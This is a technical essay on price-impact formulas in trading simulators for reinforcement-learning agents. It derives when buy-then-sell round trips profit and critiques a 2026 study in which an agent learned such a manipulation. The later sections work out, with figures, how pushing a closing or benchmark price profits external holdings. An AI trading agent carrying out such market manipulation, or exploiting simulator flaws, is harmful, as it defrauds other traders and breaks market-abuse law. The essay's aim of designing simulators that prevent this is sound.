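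Hafsi and Vittori tested the agent against trading in equal slices, with different numbers of trend followers in the simulated market. The agent's shortfall was significantly better with 24 trend followers, but the difference was not significant with six. An agent trained this way can learn how the programmed traders respond, but real traders may respond differently. Unlike replay, a responsive simulator with trend followers also includes traders whom the agent could draw into a trade.

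### What an impact model changed for NASDAQ 100 agents

Abbade and Costa compared five standard learning algorithms under a flat fee of 10 basis points per trade and under their impact model. The agents traded the NASDAQ 100 stocks on daily data from 2010 onwards, with 2025 held back for the final test. In two of the environments, each algorithm ran once with default settings and once with settings tuned by an automatic search.

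The largest change in behaviour came from TD3, an actor–critic method that takes the lower of two predictions of future reward. With default settings in the stock-trading environment, it gave these results:

| | Flat fee | Impact model |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily trading cost | $200,000 | $8,000 |
| Daily turnover (share of the portfolio traded) | 19% | 1% |
| Average trade as a share of daily volume | 1% | 0.2% |
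| Total return in the test period | 22% | 18% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Most of the fall in cost came from trading less. At 10 basis points, a daily cost of $200,000 means the agent traded about $200 million a day, which at 19% turnover implies a portfolio of about $1 billion. Over a year, that cost would add up to about 5% of the portfolio. Under the impact model, $8,000 on 1% turnover is roughly 8 basis points per dollar traded, close to the flat fee. But the less active agent also returned less, and it was the only stock-trading agent that did worse than the benchmark, an equally weighted NASDAQ 100 fund that returned 19%.

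In the tuned runs, lower costs often came with little reduction in trading. PPO, the algorithm de Witt and Pakkanen used, cut its costs by 55% in the stock-trading environment while its turnover fell only from 1.3% to 1.1%. In portfolio optimisation, tuned TD3 had higher turnover under the impact model (1.77% against 1.51%), yet its recorded costs were about 15% lower. If each run's costs come from its own cost model, much of the saving arises because small trades cost less under the impact model than under the flat fee of 10 basis points.

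Replacing the flat fee with the impact model raised some agents' returns and lowered others'. Tuned PPO returned 34% under the flat fee and 25% under the impact model, though with lower volatility, while tuned TD3 rose from 24% to 30%. In the margin environment, where all the agents did worse than the benchmark, PPO fell from 15% to 9%. SAC, another actor–critic method, made smaller trades under the impact model but paid about 10% more in costs, and its Sharpe ratio fell from −0.5 to −1.2. The Sharpe ratio of DDPG, which TD3 builds on, rose from −2.1 to 0.3 with similar costs and trade sizes, so the improvement is hard to attribute to the impact charge. Abbade and Costa report one result for each configuration, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

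Agents charged for impact still traded more as training went on. Under the impact model, tuned PPO's average trade on the training data grew from 0.25% to 0.65% of daily volume, and untuned PPO's grew from 1% to 2.4%. Tuning sometimes had a larger effect than the cost term. For SAC, it lowered trading costs under the impact model by 82%.

None of these figures can show how the price moved around the agent's own trades or whether it recovered an hour later, because the daily data give only the opening, high, low and closing prices and the volume. The $8,000 was calculated with a cost formula, not measured in a market.

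The reward forms also differ in the benchmark price they use to measure the agent's trades. In a live market, those trades can move an average or closing price, but not a price fixed before the first trade, such as the arrival price.

| Form | Example | What it charges for | Price reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact in the execution price | Zheng and colleagues | Trading speed and unsold quantity | Current market price; final market price for unsold units |
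| Fading impact in the execution price | de Witt and Pakkanen | Recent trades, departure from the target rate and unsold shares | Mid-price at the start and the market's volume-weighted average |
| Relative fall in modelled cost | Zaznov and colleagues | Modelled cost and risk of the shares still to sell | None in the reward; the starting mid-price in evaluation |
| Quadratic penalty | Zakaria and colleagues | Square of the fraction of the order sold in a minute | The stock's average price that day |
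| Revenue and regularizer | Zhang and colleagues | Distance from an even schedule | None in the reward; the time-weighted average price in evaluation |
| Order-book penalty | Hafsi and Vittori | Depth consumed and shares not bought by the deadline | Price when the order arrived |
| Portfolio return after costs | Abbade and Costa | Spread, temporary and permanent impact, through a lower return | Portfolio value on the previous day |

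## When buying and then selling back loses money, and when it pays

An agent that can both buy and sell could try to profit by buying to raise the price and then selling. In a 1991 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued that nobody can expect to profit this way, so the law need not forbid it.

Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) argue in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* that if other traders suspect a buyer knows something, her purchases raise the price. They suspect the same of her later sales, which on average bring the price back to where it began. She buys at the ask and sells at the bid, so she loses the spread. Suppose she buys 100,000 shares of the pension fund's stock in small pieces and raises the mid-price from $50.00 to $50.025. If her sales lower it by the same amount, the average mid-price is $50.0125 for both her purchases and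 her sales, and the two-cent spread costs her $2,000.

Fox and colleagues object that the price response need not be symmetric. If a trader's sales lower the price by less than her purchases raised it, she can come out ahead. Whether this happens in a real market depends on who is trading and when, but in a simulator it depends on the price formula, so a designer can work out in advance which formulas make every round trip lose money.

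### The θ/2 condition

Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, set the criterion that no round trip should have a positive expected profit for a trader who knows only how trades move the price and has no opinion about where it is heading.

Let θ be the permanent price shift per share traded, and let κ be the amount by which each share in a trade worsens the price of that same trade, measured from the market price just before it. In the Almgren and Chriss model, θ is γ and κ is η/τ. (The earlier order-book formula used κ for something else.) If the trades are q₁, q₂ and so on, with sales counted as negative, the expected price of trade k is

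S₀ + θ(q₁ + … + qₖ₋₁) + κqₖ

Multiplying each price by the size of its trade and adding up gives the expected cost:

S₀Σqₖ + θΣqⱼqₖ + κΣqₖ²

The middle sum runs over all pairs in which trade j comes before trade k. On a round trip, Σqₖ is zero, so the first term disappears. The square of Σqₖ is also zero, and it equals the sum of the squares plus twice the sum over pairs. The sum over pairs is therefore −½Σqₖ², and

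expected profit = (θ/2 − κ)Σqₖ²

Every round trip loses money if κ is greater than θ/2 and makes money if κ is smaller, whatever the order and size of its trades. Requiring κ > θ/2 is the same as requiring a positive temporary coefficient in the Almgren and Chriss cost formula. A trade that moves evenly through an order book has a κ of θ/2, so a simulator with a lower κ fills trades at better prices than such a book would.

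Suppose a designer adds the permanent impact from the Almgren and Chriss example, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ dollars per share for each share traded, to a simulator that fills every trade at the market price before the trade (κ = 0). An agent that buys 100,000 shares at $50.00 raises the price to $50.025, sells the shares there and makes $2,500. The sale brings the price back to $50.00, so the agent can repeat both trades at once. Because the profit grows with the sum of squared trades, the agent earns the most by buying and selling as much and as often as the simulator allows.

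A flat fee does not solve this. A fee of 10 basis points on a $50 stock is 5 cents a share, or 10 cents for buying and selling. The agent covers that once its purchase raises the price by 10 cents, which takes 400,000 shares. On a round trip of a million shares, the agent would gain $250,000 from the price shift and pay about $100,000 in fees.

Doubling every trade quadruples the expected profit but only doubles its standard deviation. Huberman and Stanzl call a sequence of round trips whose expected profit grows without limit, both in dollars and relative to risk, a quasi-arbitrage. An agent that weighs profit against standard deviation would therefore keep increasing its trades until it reached a size limit.

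Abbade and Costa's cost formula passes this test. It charges each trade the temporary coefficient plus half of the permanent one, so κ exceeds θ/2 by the temporary coefficient. A simulator that fills each trade at a price that includes the trade's own permanent impact also passes, because κ is then at least θ. The Almgren and Chriss example passes with daily slices, where κ is 20 times θ/2.

### Why permanent impact must be proportional to size

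The derivation above assumes that permanent impact is linear. Huberman and Stanzl show that it must be linear to rule out price manipulation if the price responds to trades the same way at all times. They allow temporary impact to take other forms, as long as it is the same for purchases and sales and the trader pays at least half of each trade's permanent price shift.

Their proof begins with the asymmetry that Fox and colleagues describe. Suppose a purchase of 1,000 shares raises the price by 1 cent, while a sale of 1,000 lowers it by 0.8 cents. A trader makes m such purchases, then m such sales. On each share, the trader pays half of the price shift that the trade causes, plus half of a two-cent spread. The gain from the asymmetry is m² dollars, because each extra purchase raises the price at which the trader sells all the other shares. The spread costs 20m dollars. The trader breaks even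 with 20 purchases and makes $8,000 with 100 purchases. No fixed cost per share can prevent this, because the gain grows with the square of the number of trades, while the cost grows only in proportion to it.

Some studies find that large purchases move prices more than large sales, and others find the reverse. Huberman and Stanzl suggest that these estimated differences may come from treating a price response that changes over time as constant.

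The same approach rules out permanent impact that grows more slowly than trade size. Suppose a square-root formula applies to every single trade, so that 1,000 shares shift the price by 1 cent and 100,000 shares shift it by 10 cents, and each trade executes at the price after its own shift. The agent buys 1,000 shares 100 times, which raises the price from $50.00 to $51.00, at an average of $50.505. It then sells all 100,000 shares in one trade at $50.90. The profit is $39,500, and the stock ends 90 cents higher although the agent holds nothing. With a linear formula of 1 cent per 1,000 shares, the sale would have taken the price back to $50.00, and the agent would have lost $50,500.

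With 200 small purchases rather than 100, the profit rises to about $171,000. A fee of 10 basis points would reduce the profit from the 100-purchase version by only about $10,000. If impact grew faster than trade size, the agent would instead make a few large purchases and then many small sales.

The problem is that the formula calculates impact separately for each trade. Nonlinear permanent impact can be safe if the price shift instead depends on the agent's total net purchases. Buying 100,000 shares in any number of pieces would then raise the price by 10 cents, and selling them all would return it to its starting level.

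### How the shape of impact limits its fading

Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, connects the way a price shift fades to the way it grows with trading speed. In his model, the price at time t is

Sₜ = S₀ + ∫ f(vₛ) G(t − s) ds + noise

where vₛ is the trading speed at an earlier time s, f gives the price shift caused by trading at that speed, and G gives the share of the shift that remains after the time t − s. Gatheral's best-known result is that if the shift fades exponentially, f must be linear. Any other shape allows a profitable round trip.

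An exponentially fading price shift is almost permanent over a short enough time. With the five-day half-life that Abbade and Costa use, about 98% of a shift remains after one trading hour. An agent that completes its round trip within an hour therefore faces nearly the same problem as under permanent impact, which must be linear to rule out profitable round trips. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (Schneider and Lillo, 2017) cites a more general result, that a nonlinear impact function f allows profitable round trips for any decay function G that is finite at time zero.

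De Witt and Pakkanen's simulator combines square-root impact with exponential fading. If this result carries over to the simulator's minute-by-minute version, an agent that could both buy and sell there could find a round trip that is profitable before other costs. Their agents can trade only in the direction of the order, so they cannot learn to do this. The problem would arise if someone reused the formula for an agent that can trade in both directions.

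Nonlinear impact may avoid profitable round trips if it fades extremely fast at first. Suppose the impact f(v) is proportional to v^δ and its decay G(t) to t^(−φ), with φ between 0 and 1. An agent buys slowly, then sells everything in a burst of length T. The burst's own impact adds a cost proportional to T^(1−δ−φ). If δ + φ is less than 1, this cost shrinks towards zero as the burst gets shorter, so the agent sells near the peak price it created. Ruling this out requires δ + φ to be at least 1. For square-root impact, φ must be at least one half, so the remaining price shift must at least halve each time the elapsed time quadruples. Schneider and Lillo note that Gatheral's conditions for this case are necessary but not sufficient, because other researchers have found profitable round trips in models that meet them.

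None of this contradicts the square-root law, which describes the total impact of a large order. Donier and colleagues prove that their latent order book, which produces the law, has no profitable round trips. In their model, the effect of a sale depends on the book left by the agent's earlier purchases, whereas the formula in the example above ignores those purchases. Itkin (2026), in *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact*, reaches a similar result with a model in which a persistent order moves the price far enough to bring in traders on the other side, whose trades offset part of the order. Impact follows roughly a square root for orders of intermediate size, and expected round-trip costs are never negative. His proof assumes that the visible depth of the book stays constant and measures costs in log-prices.

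An agent that trades several stocks can also use cross-impact, the effect of trading one asset on the price of another. Schneider and Lillo show that, when G is finite at time zero, cross-impact must be linear and symmetric. To see why it must be symmetric, suppose that impact is permanent and that each share of B bought raises the price of A by a dollars, while each share of A bought raises the price of B by b dollars. An agent buys x shares of A, buys y shares of B, sells the A shares and then sells the B shares. It gains axy on A, because buying B raised A's price. It loses bxy on B, because buying A raised B's price before the agent bought B, and selling A lowered it again before the agent sold B. The net gain is (a − b)xy, less the cost of the trades.

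Schneider and Lillo found significant violations of this symmetry between Italian government bonds on the electronic market MOT, but the spread would have made a simple strategy for exploiting them lose money. The exact conditions therefore matter more in a simulator with no spread than in a market with one.

### Buying on the way to a sale

A price-impact formula can pass Huberman and Stanzl's test and still let a trader with an order to sell lower the expected cost by also buying along the way. Klöck, Schied and Sun (2012), in *Price manipulation in a market impact model with dark pool*, credit Alfonsi, Schied and Slynko with identifying this weaker failure, called transaction-triggered price manipulation. The buying is worthwhile only because of the order, since a trader starting from nothing has no profitable round trip.

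Take the fund's million shares and a book in which each share sold lowers the price by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ dollars. Trading is possible on three days. Of any shift, 80% remains after one day and 40% after two, so the shift fades slowly at first and then faster. These are the costs before the spread:

| Schedule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Sell everything on day 1 | $125,000 |
| Sell a third each day | $97,200 |
| Sell half on day 1 and half on day 3 | $87,500 |
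| Sell 1 million, buy 1 million, sell 1 million | $75,000 |

In the cheapest schedule, the fund trades three million shares to sell one million. The first sale pushes the price down by 25 cents. On day 2, the price is still 20 cents below the starting price, and the fund buys the million shares back at an average of 7.5 cents below it. That purchase raises the price, and much of the rise remains on day 3. The last sale therefore begins 10 cents above the starting price and averages only 2.5 cents below it.

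No round trip over these three days makes money, so a designer who checked only for profitable round trips would miss the problem. With three trading days, the cheapest schedule includes a purchase whenever the shift fades less on the first day than on the second. This never happens with exponential fading, because the shift always fades most on the first day. A two-cent spread cuts the saving in the example to only about $500 compared with selling half on day 1 and half on day 3, though the best schedule still buys 200,000 shares on day 2. Even so, a seller who places large purchases could give other traders a misleading signal about demand, which Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers whether or not the purchases are profitable on their own.

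Even if an exchange allows no profitable round trips on its own, they can become possible when traders also have access to a dark pool, a venue that hides orders and takes its prices from the exchange. A trader could buy on the exchange, raising the price there, and then sell in the dark pool at the higher price without pushing it back down. Klöck and colleagues add a dark pool to the Almgren and Chriss model and find that profitable round trips are ruled out for every choice of the model's coefficients only under rather unrealistic conditions. Trades in the dark pool would have to carry an extra penalty and have their full permanent effect on the exchange price, and temporary impact on the exchange would have to leave dark-pool prices unaffected. An execution agent that chooses between venues therefore needs a test for profitable round trips that covers all the venues together, not only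 the exchange's impact formula.

### Liquidity that changes during the day

A linear formula that passes the test at every moment can still allow a profitable round trip if its coefficients change over time. Huberman and Stanzl give an example with a starting price of $10. In the first two periods, each share bought raises the price by $1, and the buyer pays the raised price. In the third period, trades do not move the price. A trader buys one share at $11 and another at $12, then sells both at $12, for a profit of $1. Buying q shares each time instead of one, then selling all 2q, gives a profit of q² dollars.

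For three trades, they derive the exact condition. Let κ₂ and κ₃ be the κ of the second and third trades, and θ₂ the permanent coefficient of the second. Neither κ may be negative, and

κ₂κ₃ ≥ θ₂²/4

With constant coefficients, the condition is again κ ≥ θ/2. It fails in the example because κ₃ is zero. Without temporary impact, the condition requires that liquidity not improve too fast. A market that becomes less liquid does not create the same opportunity to profit, since the trader would have to sell when trades move the price more.

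Daily patterns in price impact can make buying and then selling back profitable in a simulator. Suppose each share traded moves the price of the fund's stock by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ dollars in the morning and by half as much in the afternoon. An agent that buys 500,000 shares in small trades in the morning raises the price by 12.5 cents and pays an average of 6.25 cents above the starting price. Selling the shares in the afternoon lowers the price by 6.25 cents, so the agent receives an average of 9.375 cents above the starting price. It gains about $15,600, or about $5,600 after a two-cent spread. The Almgren and Chriss charge on trading speed would be many times larger than that remaining gain. Without the charge, an agent whose state includes the time of day could learn to repeat this trade every day.

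If the price shift from the purchase fades before the sale, liquidity can improve faster without making the round trip profitable. In an order book where a fraction r of the shift remains by the afternoon, buying once in the morning and selling back once in the afternoon loses money as long as the afternoon shift per share is more than 2r − 1 times the morning one. If 80% remains, the trade loses money when the afternoon figure exceeds 60% of the morning figure. If less than half remains, this particular trade is unprofitable however much liquidity improves.

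Ackermann, Kruse and Urusov (2021), in *Optimal trade execution in an order book model with stochastic liquidity parameters*, let both the depth of the order book and the rate at which price impact fades vary at random. Under the assumptions they use to solve the model, no round trip makes money if the price starts undisturbed. Profitable round trips exist if earlier trades have displaced the price and the trader can predict how it will recover. For example, a trader can buy after someone else's heavy selling and sell once the price recovers. If the agent's own previous order caused the displacement, scoring each order separately would credit the agent with the recovery but leave out the cost of the displacement.

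Fox and colleagues describe real situations in which the effect of trades on prices may change predictably. Before a company announces its earnings, dealers fear that a buyer or seller already knows the result, so they move their quotes further after each trade than they do after the announcement. A trader could buy before the announcement and sell afterwards, but she might be holding a large position when bad news arrives. Purchases also move the price more than sales when the order book has few offers to sell and many bids. Stop-loss orders that turn into purchases once the price rises past a set level have the same effect. A trader usually has to test the market with small orders to find either condition. If a simulator reproduces these situations, an agent's profit in it can come from more than a mistake in the price-impact formula.

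### What the criterion assumes

Huberman and Stanzl count only the cash a trader pays and receives on the round trip. A round trip that loses money by that measure can still be profitable for a trader with external holdings, which are positions outside the order whose value depends on the same price. If the pension fund with the contract on three million shares sells an extra 100,000 shares before the close and buys them back the next morning, the spread costs it $2,000. The sale lowers the closing price by 2.5 cents, and the fund gains $75,000 on the contract.

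The criterion also takes other traders' responses as given. In Huberman and Stanzl's model, those traders submit random orders that average zero, and price functions fixed in advance capture every reaction to the trader's own orders. A trader who draws others into a rising market gets a larger rise than the formula predicts, and may sell to them before it fades. Estimating θ and κ from past trades does not solve this, because the estimates reflect the average reaction to ordinary orders, most of which were not meant to provoke one.

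## A 2026 experiment in which an agent learned a profitable round trip

Algebra can show whether a price formula allows a profitable round trip, but not whether a learning agent will find one. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested this in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, using a simulated market whose formula allows such trades. They charged the agent for temporary impact and gave it no information about how its trades moved the price. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the 21st, and at two of three volatility levels it made a small, statistically significant profit. The paper came out in July 2026 and is listed as in press in the university record, and no revised version had appeared by October.

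### The market and the agent

The simulated price follows the Almgren and Chriss model with one change. When the agent trades v shares in a step, with sales counted as negative, the market price shifts permanently in the direction of the trade by

θ|v|^0.1

where θ is 0.0001. The agent also pays κv more than the market price before the trade, where κ is 0.0003. This is ordinary linear temporary impact. The price moves at random as well, by σ in a typical step, and the agent can trade at most 15 shares per step. The units are arbitrary, so a share can stand for a block of any size.

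If permanent impact were linear, these coefficients would make every round trip lose money, because κ is six times θ/2. With an exponent of 0.1, that no longer holds. Buying 0.07 shares raises the price by 0.77 × 10⁻⁴, while selling 1.4 shares, 20 times as many, lowers it by only 1.03 × 10⁻⁴.

The agent uses DDPG, in which the actor chooses one exact trade size for each state. The state consists of the agent's holdings, the step number and the market price. Each episode starts with no holdings, and the last step closes any open position. Training lasted 500 episodes. In the four training runs that Tsaknaki and colleagues plot, the agent began with a mix of purchases and sales and ended up buying steadily.

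### The profit from buying slowly and selling at once

For a trader who buys α shares in each of the first n steps and sells the total in equal amounts over the remaining 21 − n, Tsaknaki and colleagues derive the expected profit:

Aα^1.1 − Bα²

A = ½nθ[(n + 1) − (20 − n)(n/(21 − n))^0.1]

B = 21κn/(21 − n)

The first term of the profit is the gain from permanent impact, and the second is the temporary charge.

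The agent's pattern corresponds to n = 20, so A = 0.021 and B = 0.126. The profit is then highest when the trader buys 0.0703 shares per step, or 1.41 in total. The purchases raise the market price by 15.3 × 10⁻⁴, and the trader pays an average of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ above the starting price. Temporary impact lowers the price of the single large sale by 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, so the shares sell for 11.1 × 10⁻⁴ above the starting price. The trader makes 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per share, or 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ in total. The sale lowers the market price by only 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, so the price ends 14.3 × 10⁻⁴ above where it started, even though the trader holds no shares.

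Selling over three steps instead of one roughly doubles the profit. The best trade of this kind buys 0.184 shares in each of 18 steps and sells 1.10 in each of the last three, for an expected profit of 10.4 × 10⁻⁴. Splitting the sale saves more in temporary cost than the trader loses from the lower price on the later sales.

### Results at three levels of volatility

Tsaknaki and colleagues ran the agent's strategy on 1,000 new price paths at each of three volatility levels. They compared it with two benchmarks that use the true parameters: the best two-speed trade, and a numerical optimiser that can choose a different trade size at every step. They also tested two versions of a method that is given the form of the price equation but estimates its parameters, one from 500 simulated orders and the other from 5,000. The table gives average final cash in units of 10⁻⁴, with the printed p-values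 in brackets.

| Method | σ = 0.0168 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 11 (0.40) | 5 (0.010) | 5 (0.001) |
| Best two-speed trade | 32 (0.48) | 14 (0.07) | 13 (0.01) |
| Optimiser, true parameters | 48 (0.58) | 25 (0.11) | 23 (0.02) |
| Optimiser, estimates from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Optimiser, estimates from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |

At the highest volatility, none of the methods made a significant profit. At the two lower levels, the agent earned about 5 × 10⁻⁴, close to what the formula gives for buying over 20 steps and selling in one. Its p-value at a volatility of 0.003 should be about 0.02, since the reported t-statistic is 2.34. The agent's profit was less than 40% of what the best two-speed trade earned and less than a quarter of what the optimiser earned with the true parameters.

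Random price moves average out, so a fixed round trip has the same expected profit at every volatility. This contradicts Tsaknaki and colleagues' conclusion that high volatility prevents anyone from exploiting the opportunity. Higher volatility does make the profit harder to detect. At a volatility of 0.0168, the agent's final cash had a standard deviation of 0.0434, almost 90 times a profit of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so a reliable test would need tens of thousands of runs.

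The highest volatility level is also less realistic than it looks. Tsaknaki and colleagues took the daily volatility of Microsoft shares in April 2018 and scaled it to 0.39 days, the average duration of the orders that Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005) studied in *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*. The result is the volatility over a whole order, but the simulator applies it at each of the 21 steps, which makes the price 4.6 times too volatile over the episode. Spread evenly over the steps, it would be about 0.0037 per step, just above the middle level in the table.

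The agent's two significant results may also not be independent. For the agent and both benchmarks, average cash rises almost linearly with volatility σ, and the standard deviation of cash rises in proportion to σ. Reusing the same random draws at all three volatility levels, scaled by σ, would produce this pattern. If the draws were reused, removing the shared noise leaves 10.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the two-speed trade, exactly as the formula predicts, and about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the agent. The spread of the agent's results suggests that it bought about 0.048 shares per step, two thirds of the best size for its pattern. The formula predicts 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ for that size.

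### The rival that had to estimate the parameters

Tsaknaki and colleagues mainly claim that the agent can beat a trader who knows the correct model but has to estimate its parameters from limited data. With 500 training episodes, the agent did far better than the rival with 500 orders at every volatility. With 5,000 orders, the rival did better than the agent at the lowest volatility. At 0.003 it averaged only 1 × 10⁻⁴, and although the paper calls this profit significant, only 5% of 100 repetitions rejected the hypothesis of zero expected cash, which is the rate expected by chance from a test at the 5% level.

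The comparison puts the rival at an unnecessary disadvantage. In this simulator, the price of each trade differs from the market price before it by exactly κv, so a trader who recorded both prices could calculate κ from a single trade. The rival estimates κ from average prices over whole orders. With 500 orders at the highest volatility, the standard error of its estimate was 17 × 10⁻⁴, while the true value was 3 × 10⁻⁴. The agent's reward deducts the temporary charge using the true κ.

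Underestimating κ probably explains much of the rival's heavy losses, because it makes large trades look cheap and so leads to too many of them. A single trade at the 15-share limit incurs a temporary-impact cost of 0.0675, more than 100 times the agent's profit. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the agent can find a profitable trade than that it is more efficient at this than a well-designed model-based method.

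### A reward with the wrong sign

Tsaknaki and colleagues print the agent's reward as

r = Sv − κv²

where S is the market price and v is positive for purchases. A purchase costs money, so its cash flow is −Sv − κv². The temporary charge has the right sign, but the printed price term rewards the agent for spending cash. Added up over a round trip, that term favours buying at high prices and selling at low ones. Macrì and Lillo had used the same form in 2024 for an agent that could only sell, with v as the number of shares sold. There the sign was correct, so the formula may have carried over from the earlier work.

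Tsaknaki and colleagues use the printed formula to explain why the agent buys first. The reward for a single step is highest when the agent buys S/2κ shares. If the starting price is 1, as their use of percentage volatility implies, that is about 1,667 shares, far above the limit of 15. In an appendix, they reverse the sign of the price term so that the reward matches the cash flow. The agent then sells first, and its trades stay about the same size.

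The sign problem does not invalidate the measured profit, because the tests measure cash rather than reward. The market also treats purchases and sales symmetrically, so selling first and buying back should earn as much as the agent's original trade. However, the paper reports only training curves for the corrected reward, not test profits.

How much the agent learned about price impact remains uncertain. Under either reward function, it starts by trading in the direction that earns an immediate reward, and the rule that closes its position at the end completes the round trip. The training method also discounts later rewards by 1% per step. At a price of 1, selling a share in the first step and buying it back in the last adds about 0.18 to the discounted score, even if the price never moves. That is roughly 500 times the profit per share from price impact in the worked example.

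The small size of the trades is better evidence that the agent learned something about its costs. The pattern of 20 purchases and one sale is profitable only below about 0.137 shares per step, less than 1% of the limit, and the agent appears to have stayed well below that. But the discounting would favour much larger trades, so the published training set-up does not explain why the agent kept its trades so small. Tsaknaki and colleagues do not report a control run with linear permanent impact, where every round trip loses money. Such a run would show whether the agent stops trading when there is nothing to gain.

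### How realistic an exponent of 0.1 is

The profit depends heavily on the exponent in the permanent impact formula. Almgren and colleagues estimated it from 29,509 orders in S&P 500 stocks that Citigroup executed between December 2001 and June 2003. They measured permanent impact half an hour after each order's last trade and found an exponent of 0.891, with a standard error of 0.10. This estimate is consistent with linear impact and about eight standard errors above 0.1. They preferred a linear form on theoretical grounds but estimated the exponent from the data instead of assuming it.

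Tsaknaki and colleagues justify concave impact by citing studies of the immediate price impact of individual trades, which includes the part that later fades. Almgren and colleagues found concave temporary impact, with an exponent of 0.600. The simulated market has nearly the reverse of their pattern, with linear temporary impact and strongly concave permanent impact.

The next table applies the two-speed formula with different exponents, leaving θ, κ and the 21 steps unchanged.

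| Permanent impact exponent | Best two-speed trade | Shares bought | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the experiment) | Buy for 18 steps, sell for 3 | 3.3 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.5 (a square root) | Buy for 17 steps, sell for 4 | 1.3 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.891 (the 2005 estimate) | Buy for 17 steps, sell for 4 | 0.00001 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1 (linear) | None | 0 | 0 |

At the 2005 estimate, a profitable round trip is still possible in theory, but its profit is less than a trillionth of that in the experiment. With a square root, the profit is about a nineteenth of that in the experiment. *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2019) cites one theory in which the lasting shift is proportional to order size and another in which it follows a square root. Their exponents, 1 and 0.5, are both far from 0.1. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation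 Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) also found that the self-sustaining trading cycles in its simulated market disappeared under linear impact.

Real price shifts also fade. Bucci and colleagues studied more than eight million orders by US institutional investors and found that, on average, about two thirds of the peak impact remained at the end of the day, and that it kept fading for weeks. In the experiment, the price keeps the whole shift from every purchase until the final sale, which overstates what a trader could collect at the end.

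### What the temporary charge did

The temporary charge limited the size of the round trip but could not make it unprofitable. Without the charge, a trader using the 20-and-1 pattern would profit most by building up 15 shares, the most it can sell in the last step, for a profit of 153 × 10⁻⁴. With the charge, the most profitable position is 1.41 shares, and the profit is 30 times smaller. At that size, the charge offsets 55% of the gain from moving the price.

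Raising κ shrinks the trade further but does not remove the profit. Doubling it cuts the most profitable size by 54% and the profit by 57%. The charge grows with the square of the trade size, while the gain grows only slightly faster than the trade size, so the gain is always larger for small enough trades. A profitable size exists whenever A is positive, and A does not depend on κ. A designer who responded by increasing the charge on trading speed would get an agent that still profits from moving the price, but with smaller orders.

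The simulated market has no spread. Adding one would have a different effect, because the cost of a spread falls only in proportion to trade size. A half-spread above 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ would make every two-speed round trip in this market lose money. In the Citigroup sample, the average half-spread was 0.07% of the price, or 7 × 10⁻⁴ on a price of 1.

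## Pushing a closing or benchmark price to raise the value of other holdings

The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained began and ended each episode with no holdings, so it could profit only from the trades themselves. An agent with external holdings can lose money on a round trip and still profit overall, because its trades also move the price used to value those holdings. For many contracts, that price is a fixing, meaning a closing, settlement or benchmark price published at a set time. Linear permanent impact rules out profitable round trips but does not remove the profit on external holdings, and neither does a higher charge for trading fast.

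### A linear gain and a quadratic cost

Suppose an agent holds Q contracts, each of which gains a dollar when the fixing rises by a dollar. It buys v shares over one period before the fixing and sells them over one period afterwards. Prices follow the Almgren and Chriss model, in which γ is the permanent price shift per share and ε is half the spread plus fees. Let η be the temporary impact per share of a trade that takes one period.

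The agent buys at S₀ + ε + ηv. Its purchase lifts the market price to S₀ + γv, which becomes the fixing, and it then sells at S₀ + γv − ε − ηv. The two trades together lose (2η − γ)v² + 2εv, while the contracts gain γvQ, so

profit = γvQ − (2η − γ)v² − 2εv

The gain on the contracts grows in proportion to v, and the impact cost in proportion to v². The impact cost is therefore negligible for a small enough purchase, so some push is profitable whenever γQ > 2ε, meaning that the first share bought adds more to the value of the contracts than it costs in spread and fees. The temporary coefficient η does not affect this condition, but it does affect the size of the most profitable push, which is (γQ − 2ε) / [2(2η − γ)] shares.

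With a million contracts, γ at 10⁻⁶ and no spread, the results for three values of η are:

| η | Best push | Rise in the fixing | Gain on the contracts | Loss on the trades | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 167,000 shares | 16.7 cents | $167,000 | $83,000 | $83,000 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 71,000 shares | 7.1 cents | $71,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 33,000 shares | 3.3 cents | $33,000 | $17,000 | $17,000 |

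Each doubling of η cuts the net gain by a little more than half but never to zero. A limit on order size also works poorly, because the first shares of a push earn the most. In the first row, an agent limited to 20,000 shares, about an eighth of the most profitable size, would still make $18,800.

An agent can make this profit without the unusual impact shapes of the last experiment. With linear permanent impact and the same coefficients, an agent holding ten contracts in the market of Tsaknaki and colleagues could buy one share, sell it after the fixing and make 5 × 10⁻⁴, about as much as their agent earned with the strongly concave formula.

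### What the pension fund could earn

The pension fund holds a contract on three million shares that gains when the closing price falls, so it would sell first and buy back later. The earlier estimate for 100,000 shares, a $75,000 gain on the contract and a $2,000 spread cost, left out temporary impact. With the Almgren and Chriss coefficients, and a full trading day to sell and another to buy back, temporary impact costs $47,500, which reduces the net gain to $25,500. The most profitable size is about 77,000 shares, which nets $28,000.

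The penalty on trading speed greatly reduces the profit if the fund hurries. If it sold in the last half hour and bought back within half an hour the next morning, the best push would be only 5,600 shares and the profit $2,100. But when impact is permanent, the fund can trade slowly. Spreading each side over five days instead of one multiplies the profit by five, to about $140,000, because the price shift lasts until the fixing while the temporary cost shrinks. An agent penalized for speed would therefore learn to push the price slowly.

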